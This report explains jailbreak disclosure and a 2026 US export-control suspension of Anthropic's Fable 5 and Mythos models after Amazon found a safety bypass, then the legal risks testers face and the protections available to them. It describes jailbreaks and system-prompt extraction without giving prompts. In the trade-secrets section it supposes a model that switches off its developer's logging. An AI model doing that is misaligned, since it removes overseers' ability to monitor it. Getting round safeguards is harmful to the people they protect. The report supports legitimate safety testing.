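On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another subject. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he mentioned the bypass, the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. The conversation sounds less accidental in Politico's account, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), which quotes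 a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, senior officials met in the morning and later held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government rang at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that applied export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to both models. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched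 both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

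### The conflicting accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei had refused, and the government had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). In a post quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Sacks accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

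Anthropic had published its own account on the evening of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

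These versions are partly compatible, because Amodei may have declined to fix the bypass because he thought it was minor. They differ more on how much warning Anthropic had. One official told Axios that talks had gone on for hours from early Friday. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Even on the officials' timetable, Anthropic had less than a day. It would have struggled to build and test a new filter in that time, so in practice it could meet the demand to fix or withdraw the model only by withdrawing it.

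Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, read Amazon's report because Anthropic privately asked for her opinion. She told Axios that the official reaction was "way out of line" with what Amazon's researchers had found. She adds in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known flaws or flaws they had planted themselves. She argues that defenders need a model that will repair such code, and that any attempt to block this would make the model worse for them.

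Moussouris is well qualified to judge, having co-written the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, but Anthropic chose her, which may also have made things worse. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". A developer or tester who wants an outside opinion to settle a dispute should look for a reviewer both sides accept in advance. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the bypass was.

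Officials may have had other reasons to act. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when discussing the bypass. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that the administration was already angry with Anthropic for giving Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials believed had ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls then, but held off after Anthropic cut the company's access. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, though Sacks denied any connection.

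According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If so, Anthropic couldn't have ended the suspension just by repairing Fable 5 to block Amazon's technique. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

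### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all weaker than Fable 5, could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Taking Fable 5 offline therefore did little to stop attackers from getting the help that Amazon had documented.

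But these tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which seem to have been fairly easy to find. A stronger model might find more flaws than a weaker one in harder code. If the same technique let Fable 5 find a dozen unknown flaws in a bank's software where Opus 4.8 found two, the officials' alarm would look much more reasonable. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a comparison of this kind.

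While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris, who had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking this one technique but right about the effect on legitimate users. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations that Amazon didn't try.

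Researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the administration, because Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses such risks. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline the same day. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall while still worrying about one gap.

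### A dispute with no agreed scale or timetable

Unlike xAI, which was unresponsive, Anthropic had read Amazon's report, checked the technique and asked an outside expert about it. It disputed the severity, and it had no agreed way to settle that dispute with the government. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that developers had no common standard for ranking jailbreaks and that governments had none for deciding when to act. Under the severity scale it later drafted, its own test results would probably put the bypass at the lowest level. Officials might have rejected those results, but a third party could then have checked a specific claim about what weaker models can do.

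The escalation also came long before any normal repair period would have ended. Amazon tested Fable 5 after its release, so Anthropic had had the report for at most about two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. Google's Project Zero gives vendors seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw, which would have given Anthropic until at least 16 June. Anthropic had its new classifier ready by 30 June, well within CERT/CC's 45 days. But it regarded the behaviour as a borderline case of low-risk work, so it might not have built the classifier without the government's pressure.

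Officials had few established steps between asking Anthropic to cooperate and forcing it to. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era scheme under which the Commerce Department would have collected developers' safety test results. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for government testing before release. With a working process, CAISI could have spent a few days reproducing Amazon's result and then asked for a specific repair.

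Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet restricted all foreign nationals and didn't explain what military use the models enabled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but calls the order a "standardless export letter". He also notes that Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after a third-party assessment. Both sides therefore accepted that officials should sometimes stop a release, but Amodei wanted published rules and protection against political favouritism.

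Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. He also called the restrictions a step towards objective standards for the whole government, as Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. He may prove right, but developers had no such standards to consult in June.

### Whether an independent researcher would have been heard

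An independent researcher with the same finding would probably not have reached Bessent within days. Jassy already had a call scheduled with the White House. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to use Mythos. Sacks described the source of the warning as a trusted partner of both sides. Officials may also have found the warning more credible because it could hurt Amazon's investment.

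That same week, shortly after Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator publicly made a roughly comparable claim to have jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic examined the examples and denied that they showed a real jailbreak. The published accounts of the government's decision don't mention this claim. Barton-Cooper's chemical-weapons jailbreak sounds far worse than Amazon's bypass, but no person replied to him.

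These two comparisons suggest that the reporter's position can matter at least as much as the severity of the finding, though neither comparison is exact. Anthropic said that some of Pliny's examples didn't come from Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper wrote to a different developer about a different danger.

A stranger's report may now have a somewhat better chance of reaching officials through Anthropic. The company has promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government about them, and it said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic would still decide whether a report was significant enough to pass on.

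### Encouragement or warning

A tester who has waited months for a reply might find this case encouraging. The government got two models withdrawn on the day it first demanded their withdrawal, and Anthropic built a new safeguard in under three weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Other developers have reason to take that seriously, especially since Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has tools to limit a model's distribution.

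The suspension seems to have done little for safety relative to the disruption it caused. If weaker models could already do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, the suspension barely hindered attackers, but it deprived defenders of a useful tool for more than two weeks. The power to suspend a model would also be much less useful against an open-weight model.

After this, testers who only want a repair could reasonably hesitate to call an official. Jassy had said that all frontier models worried him, but the government acted against one company. Amazon employees joked that their employer had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon can survive an awkward relationship with Anthropic, but a small evaluator whose warning took a client's main product offline might never get another contract. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage developers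 from being open with the government (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic has so far done the opposite, at least publicly, by offering officials earlier access to its models and safeguards. But it still regards Washington as a threat to its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's October IPO filing warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety.

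The public evidence suggests that the response was out of proportion to the bypass. But the case is a poor guide to how officials would treat an ordinary report, because they already distrusted Anthropic and the warning came from one of its largest investors. An independent researcher with a jailbreak for chemical weapons is more likely to be ignored than to cause a worldwide shutdown. A tester reporting on a company that is already fighting the government has more reason to worry about an overreaction. They could put the warning in writing, include a comparison with weaker models, and state what response the finding would justify, such as a new filter within two weeks. Officials could still overreact, but they would have a more modest option to consider.

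Several pieces of evidence would help to show whether the government was right to act so fast:

- A test of the original Fable 5 on harder, unfamiliar code, with Amazon's technique, would show whether the bypass gave attackers more than weaker models did.
- Any CAISI or National Security Agency assessment from before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June would show what officials knew when they sent the letter. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for the government's analysis on 18 June.
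- Anthropic's usage records would show whether anyone else had used the technique. The company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

Later cases would better show whether testers should fear a repeat. If officials received a similar report about another developer's model and gave that developer a week to respond, the Fable 5 order would look like a product of the feud with Anthropic. CAISI and the developers could also publish how many reports they received from outsiders before and after June 2026. A sharp fall would suggest that the suspension had scared testers out of reporting, though the reporting channels that opened soon afterwards would make the numbers harder to interpret.

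## Legal risks of testing and of breaking confidentiality

A developer that resents a tester's escalation can close the tester's account, sue, or ask prosecutors to bring charges. Under US law, the most frightening claims, such as hacking, are hard to apply to ordinary prompting. Breach of an NDA is a much more plausible claim, so a tester's legal risk depends more on the agreements they have signed than on their prompts. But a lone researcher may be unable to afford to defend even a weak lawsuit.

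### Terms of use and account bans

To win a claim for breach of its terms of use, a developer has to show that the tester accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Acceptance and breach are usually easy to show, because users agree to the terms when they open an account and most developers forbid requests for harmful output. Loss is harder to show, because a few hundred prompts use little computing time and any damage to the developer's reputation comes mostly from the flaw itself.

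The most likely penalty is account closure, which a developer can impose without going to court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a researcher who reported that the image generator Midjourney was reproducing copyrighted material. Midjourney banned him, then banned the two accounts he opened to finish the project, and kept his subscription fees. Another team left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiments, partly because repeated failed attempts got accounts suspended.

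Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that developers discourage safety research by implicitly threatening account bans. A ban is especially harmful to academics who need the same account for other work. Testers should use a separate account for testing if the terms allow it, and should save their transcripts outside the account they test with before sending a report.

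### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, applies to anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a company can sue, usually by showing that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. A developer might lose that much just by investigating the tester, but it would struggle to show that the tester lacked authorisation if they typed prompts into a public product from a valid account.

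The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the system, whatever his reason. By the same reasoning, a tester with access to a model doesn't exceed that access by sending it a forbidden prompt. But the Court left open whether a contract can ever set the limits of access, so testers still face some risk.

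The risk is higher after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate the CFAA. But it held that Power Ventures did violate the law by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A tester who receives a similar letter should speak to a lawyer before opening another account.

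Tests of AI agents can also affect other people's computers. If a tester lets an agent break into a real company's website to show that the agent can hack, that company may have a strong CFAA claim, and the AI developer's permission is no defence. Testers should run hacking tests on targets they have built themselves.

In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and the researcher must design it to avoid harm. The results must serve primarily to make the class of product tested, or its users, safer. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors consider what the person did and what they intended.

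A search for weapons jailbreaks arguably counts as a search for a security flaw, since the tester is looking for a way around a safeguard. A test for deception or bias is harder to describe that way. HackerOne therefore asked the Justice Department to explore a policy for AI testing, in its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024). The department said it was revising its guidance on disclosure programmes to encourage AI red teaming, or adversarial testing, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

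The US Department of Justice's policy doesn't bind courts, companies or states, as *Policy Pulse* notes. Testers in the UK have even less protection, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no statutory defence for security researchers. The British campaign CyberUp is calling for one that would depend on the harm and benefit of the research, its proportionality, and the researcher's intent and competence. A statutory defence would be more secure than the American policy, which the department can withdraw.

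### The anti-circumvention rule

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. To use it against a tester, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are such a measure and that the tester circumvented them. Researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption for AI trustworthiness research, which covers bias and other harmful outputs. In October 2024 the Office recommended refusing it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted its recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

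The refusal helped testers, because the Office's reasoning was that section 1201 probably doesn't apply to their work. The Office considered three common techniques:

- **Opening new accounts:** A person who logs in with valid credentials hasn't bypassed the login system, even if they are breaking the terms of use. Most district courts that have considered the question agree.
- **Avoiding rate limits:** A tester who spaces out requests is complying with the limit. Switching between internet addresses probably isn't circumvention either.
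- **Using jailbreak prompts:** Users don't need a password or anything like one to get past a model's safeguards, since countless ordinary prompts pass through them. The system also appears to process a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises the Office on exemptions, mostly agreed. But it thought using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide a model, would be circumvention. Testers rarely need the system prompt to show that a model gives dangerous answers, and they should avoid extracting it.

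The Copyright Office's opinion is not an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security.

The two agencies also disagreed about whether section 1201 was deterring research. The Copyright Office wanted an example of a project that researchers had abandoned because of the law, and nobody supplied one. NTIA accepted researchers' statements that the law deterred them. NTIA's position is reasonable, since abandoned projects leave few records. But the Office was right that an exemption would not have stopped developers from closing accounts.

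The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering exemptions for the three years from October 2027. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments. The case for an AI research exemption would be stronger with the kind of example that was missing in 2024.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer would have to show that the tester acquired a secret by improper means, such as theft or deception, or disclosed it despite a duty to keep it confidential. An independent researcher's jailbreak rarely meets either condition, because the researcher wrote the prompt and the developer offers the model's answers to anyone with an account. Federal law also excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. A developer would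 have a better argument if the researcher had extracted and published a system prompt.

A contracted evaluator faces much more legal risk. If METR had published GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought without permission, OpenAI could have sued for trade secret misappropriation as well as breach of contract. A federal court can add up to twice the ordinary damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

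A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The immunity applies only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity has several gaps:

- A dangerous finding need not involve any violation of law, because a developer may be free to release a dangerous model.
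- Foreign officials, journalists and other developers are not on the list of permitted recipients. An American evaluator who sends a trade secret to the EU AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute can't rely on this immunity.
- The immunity applies to trade secret law and doesn't mention contracts, so the developer may still sue for breach of an NDA.
- The statute protects "an individual". It covers an evaluator's staff more clearly than the organisation that employs them.

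Suppose an evaluator finds that a model switches off its developer's logging, and the developer releases the model anyway. If the developer is large and promised working monitoring in its published safety framework, the release might violate California's SB 53. The evaluator's staff could then take the evidence in confidence to the state's attorney general. Without that promise, the staff might have no violation to report, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

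The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive is broader on this point. It protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they act to protect the general public interest, and it doesn't limit them to telling lawyers and officials.

### When courts refuse to enforce an NDA

To win damages for breach of an NDA, a developer must show that the agreement is valid, that the tester disclosed something it covers, and that the disclosure caused a loss. The developer can also ask a court to block publication. Courts routinely enforce NDAs, so a bounty participant who posts a jailbreak online in breach of the programme's terms would have a weak defence, even if the developer had already fixed the flaw.

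A tester who reports to the government has a better defence. US courts can refuse to enforce a contract term when a public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A term that would conceal a crime is a standard example. In *Fomby-Denson v. Department of the Army* (2001), a federal appeals court refused to read a settlement agreement as preventing the army from reporting suspected crimes to the police.

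An older case, *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972), is closer to an evaluator's situation. The owners of an oil well hired a company to survey it and made the company promise to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbour's land. The surveyors told the neighbour, and the owners sued them for breach of contract, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise. Like an AI evaluator, the surveyors had learned about the problem only because their client had paid them to take measurements.

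Specific rules can also override an NDA. For example, the SEC prohibits using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to it. This rule could protect an evaluator who had evidence that a developer had misled investors about its safeguards.

Taking too many files can undermine the defence. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee copied about 11 gigabytes of her employer's files while preparing a fraud claim on the government's behalf. The court ruled against her because she couldn't justify taking so much. An evaluator should therefore start with a summary and the few records that support it.

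These cases all involved suspected wrongdoing. If a developer hasn't broken the law, an evaluator who warns CAISI would have to argue that preventing severe harm alone justifies overriding the NDA. A judge might agree if the evidence was strong and the warning confidential, but the outcome would be hard to predict. The developer would also have reasons not to sue, since a lawsuit would draw attention to the finding and might force the developer to hand over its internal messages about it.

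### What developers' safe harbours promise

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* proposed in 2024 that developers voluntarily offer researchers a safe harbour. This would have to cover more than lawsuits, because a developer could promise not to sue and still close a researcher's account. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

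OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary security rules exclude jailbreaks, so a tester should ask for written confirmation that any promise not to sue covers jailbreak testing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists. One successful prompt might prove that a jailbreak exists, but a tester needs many more to show that it is universal.

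IBM's safe harbour (2025) closely follows the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, but it adds "and IBM" to the individuals and public that the research must avoid harming. A tester could reasonably worry that IBM would count bad publicity as harm.

HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne says it covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. The terms are better for testers than most in two respects. A company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively after a disagreement.

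Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour, for traditional security research, is on by default in new programmes. Opting in doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can display the AI badge and still refuse to handle jailbreak reports. A tester should check for the badge and then read the scope.

A safe harbour also helps against a CFAA claim, because a developer that has authorised the research would struggle to argue that the access was unauthorised. But a promise not to sue over testing doesn't release testers from an NDA.

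### Exceptions to ask for before signing

Since the bounty NDAs don't clearly allow warnings to governments or other developers, a tester should ask for written exceptions before signing, in words such as these:

- **Governments:** "The tester may tell any government body responsible for public safety or AI, in confidence, about a risk of severe harm, whether or not anyone has broken the law." The agreement should name the UK and EU bodies as well as the American ones.
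- **Advisers:** "The tester may show the finding to a lawyer, and to a specialist who agrees to keep it confidential." The specialist could then check the developer's severity grade.
- **Other developers:** "The tester may privately warn any developer whose model has the same flaw."
- **Publication:** "After a fix, or 90 days after the report if that comes first, the tester may publish the model's name, the dates and a general description of the flaw, without hazardous detail."
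- **Earlier work:** "This agreement doesn't cover anything the tester knew before signing or discovers independently of the programme." The tester should keep dated records to prove this.
- **No punishment:** "The developer will not sue the tester, close the tester's accounts or withhold a reward because the tester used these exceptions." They should remain in force after the agreement ends and override any conflicting term.

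A developer running a large bounty may refuse to negotiate with individuals. The government exception is the most important one to insist on, because it covers cases where nobody has broken the law, which the trade secret immunity does not. The developer also gives up little by agreeing to it, since the finding stays confidential.

| | Independent researcher | Bounty participant | Contracted evaluator |
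|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Account ban is the likeliest penalty | Low risk if the work is within scope | Low risk if the agreement authorises the tests |
| CFAA | Unlikely with a valid account; riskier after a ban | Very unlikely within scope | Very unlikely within the agreed access |
| Section 1201 | Unlikely for jailbreak prompts | Unlikely for jailbreak prompts | Unlikely within the agreed access |
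| Trade secrets | Low risk unless they extract hidden material | Depends on what the developer has shared | Serious risk if they disclose internal material |
| NDA | None to breach | Serious risk if they disclose without consent | Serious risk if they disclose without consent |
| Most useful protection | Freedom to publish; a safe harbour that covers jailbreaks | The programme's safe harbour and written exceptions | Written exceptions; § 1833(b) for staff who report a suspected violation |

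Barton-Cooper was in the first column when he wrote his essay about reporting to xAI. xAI could have closed his account and might have had a claim for breach of its terms, but it would have struggled to show that his prompts caused much loss. If he had tested the same model under a typical NDA, xAI could have sued him over the essay itself.

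## Whether whistleblower laws cover outside testers

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing. Unlike a safe harbour or an exception in an NDA, this protection doesn't depend on the developer's consent. But legislators wrote these laws for workers who might lose their jobs, and most external testers don't work for the developer. How much a law helps them depends on whom it covers, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what a court can do if the developer retaliates.

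### Shane Jones and the Federal Trade Commission

Shane Jones was a software engineering manager at Microsoft but an outsider to OpenAI. In his spare time, he found what he considered a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He reported it to Microsoft in December 2023, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, but deleted the letter after Microsoft's lawyers objected.

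In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington's state attorney general. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. By then he was also complaining that Copilot Designer, a Microsoft product that used OpenAI's technology, produced violent and sexualised images from harmless prompts. OpenAI replied that it had investigated his report immediately and that his technique didn't bypass its safety systems. Microsoft pointed to its internal channels for employees' concerns.

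Within days of the FTC letter becoming public, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. The letter and the news coverage appeared at the same time, so it is hard to tell which led Microsoft to act.

Jones needed protection from his employer, Microsoft, but part of his complaint concerned OpenAI, where he didn't work. He also had no obvious violation of law to report. Outside testers are often in the same position, with a complaint about a company that doesn't employ them and no obvious violation to report.

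### California's SB 53

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to a "covered employee". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't specify the employer, so a METR evaluator could argue that they are an employee who assesses these risks.

A court would probably reject that argument. An official analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. If they meant to exclude the developer's own contractors, they are unlikely to have meant to include the staff of a separate organisation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also concludes that evaluators get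 no protection, even for helping a government investigation. It suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The threshold is high because the risk must meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Other employees can report only violations of law, including violations of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about the developer's safety framework.

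The law permits danger reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The law does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, another developer or an outside evaluator.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). The law also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The state's own penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, which the Institute for Law & AI considers far too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

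SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates and send its directors a quarterly summary. Outside testers would benefit from such a channel, but the law doesn't require developers to open it to anyone except covered employees.

The attorney general's whistleblower hotline is open to anyone with information about a possible violation, and staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. An evaluator could use it, but would have no claim under SB 53 if the developer found out and ended the contract. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and lets them report a danger to public health or safety without identifying a violation.

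### The federal bill

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. However, the text of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person in exchange for work. This leads to different results for different testers:

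- A freelancer whom OpenAI pays to attack a model would have protection against OpenAI.
- A METR employee would have protection against METR, which pays their salary, but not against the developer whose model they test.
- Transluce's staff would be even further from qualifying in their OpenAI pilot, because OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce a fee.
- A bounty participant could argue that a reward is payment for work, but the argument would be weak if the developer had rejected the submission and paid nothing.

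The bill covers more kinds of reports than SB 53. People may report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger", which comes close to describing an unresponsive developer. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider this danger standard the bill's most important feature because many serious AI risks are not yet illegal. Federal employees have had a similar protection for decades.

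Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to remove the words about failing to respond. Under the current wording, a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one. Inadequacy would be easy to prove against a developer that had sent only an automated reply, but much harder against one that had replied politely and disputed the severity. Removing the words would help in the second case without hurting anyone in the first.

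The bill would protect covered people who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, the attorney general, or a manager or colleague able to act. CAISI, the US testing centre, might not count because it isn't a regulator. The bill wouldn't protect public disclosure or a warning to another developer.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and request a jury trial. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that cover legal costs. A contract couldn't waive these rights. But the remedies are designed for people with salaries, and reinstatement would do little for a tester who never worked for the developer.

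Testers can't rely on the bill yet. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee in 2025. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October. An introduced amendment isn't automatically part of the bill, and both chambers must agree on the final text.

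If the whistleblower bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process. They could then add evaluators' staff to the definition.

### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

In the US, SEC Rule 21F-17 already covers every kind of tester, but only for reports of possible securities violations. It bars companies from using NDAs, or threatening to enforce them, to stop anyone from making such a report, whether or not that person is an employee. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the SEC.

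Gitau and colleagues emphasise that the SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. A bounty NDA without an exception for the SEC could therefore be a problem for a developer even if no participant has ever tried to report anything.

A whistleblower's report must concern securities law, so an ignored jailbreak isn't enough by itself. But if the developer had told investors that it promptly investigated every credible jailbreak, the ignored one might show that this was false.

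The main remedy under the rule is SEC action against the company. A separate provision lets whistleblowers sue for retaliation, but they can sue only an employer. An individual whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million may also receive 10% to 30% of the money.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, may protect some evaluators' staff. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the law's whistleblower protection to employees of a public company's contractors. An evaluator working under contract for Google or Meta could try to rely on that ruling when reporting suspected shareholder fraud.

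### The European ladder

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which dates from 2019, deals most directly with an organisation that doesn't answer. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It has three steps:

1. **Internal report.** Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to give feedback. If they don't acknowledge it, the three months begin when the seven days end, so a company can't delay the deadline by staying silent.
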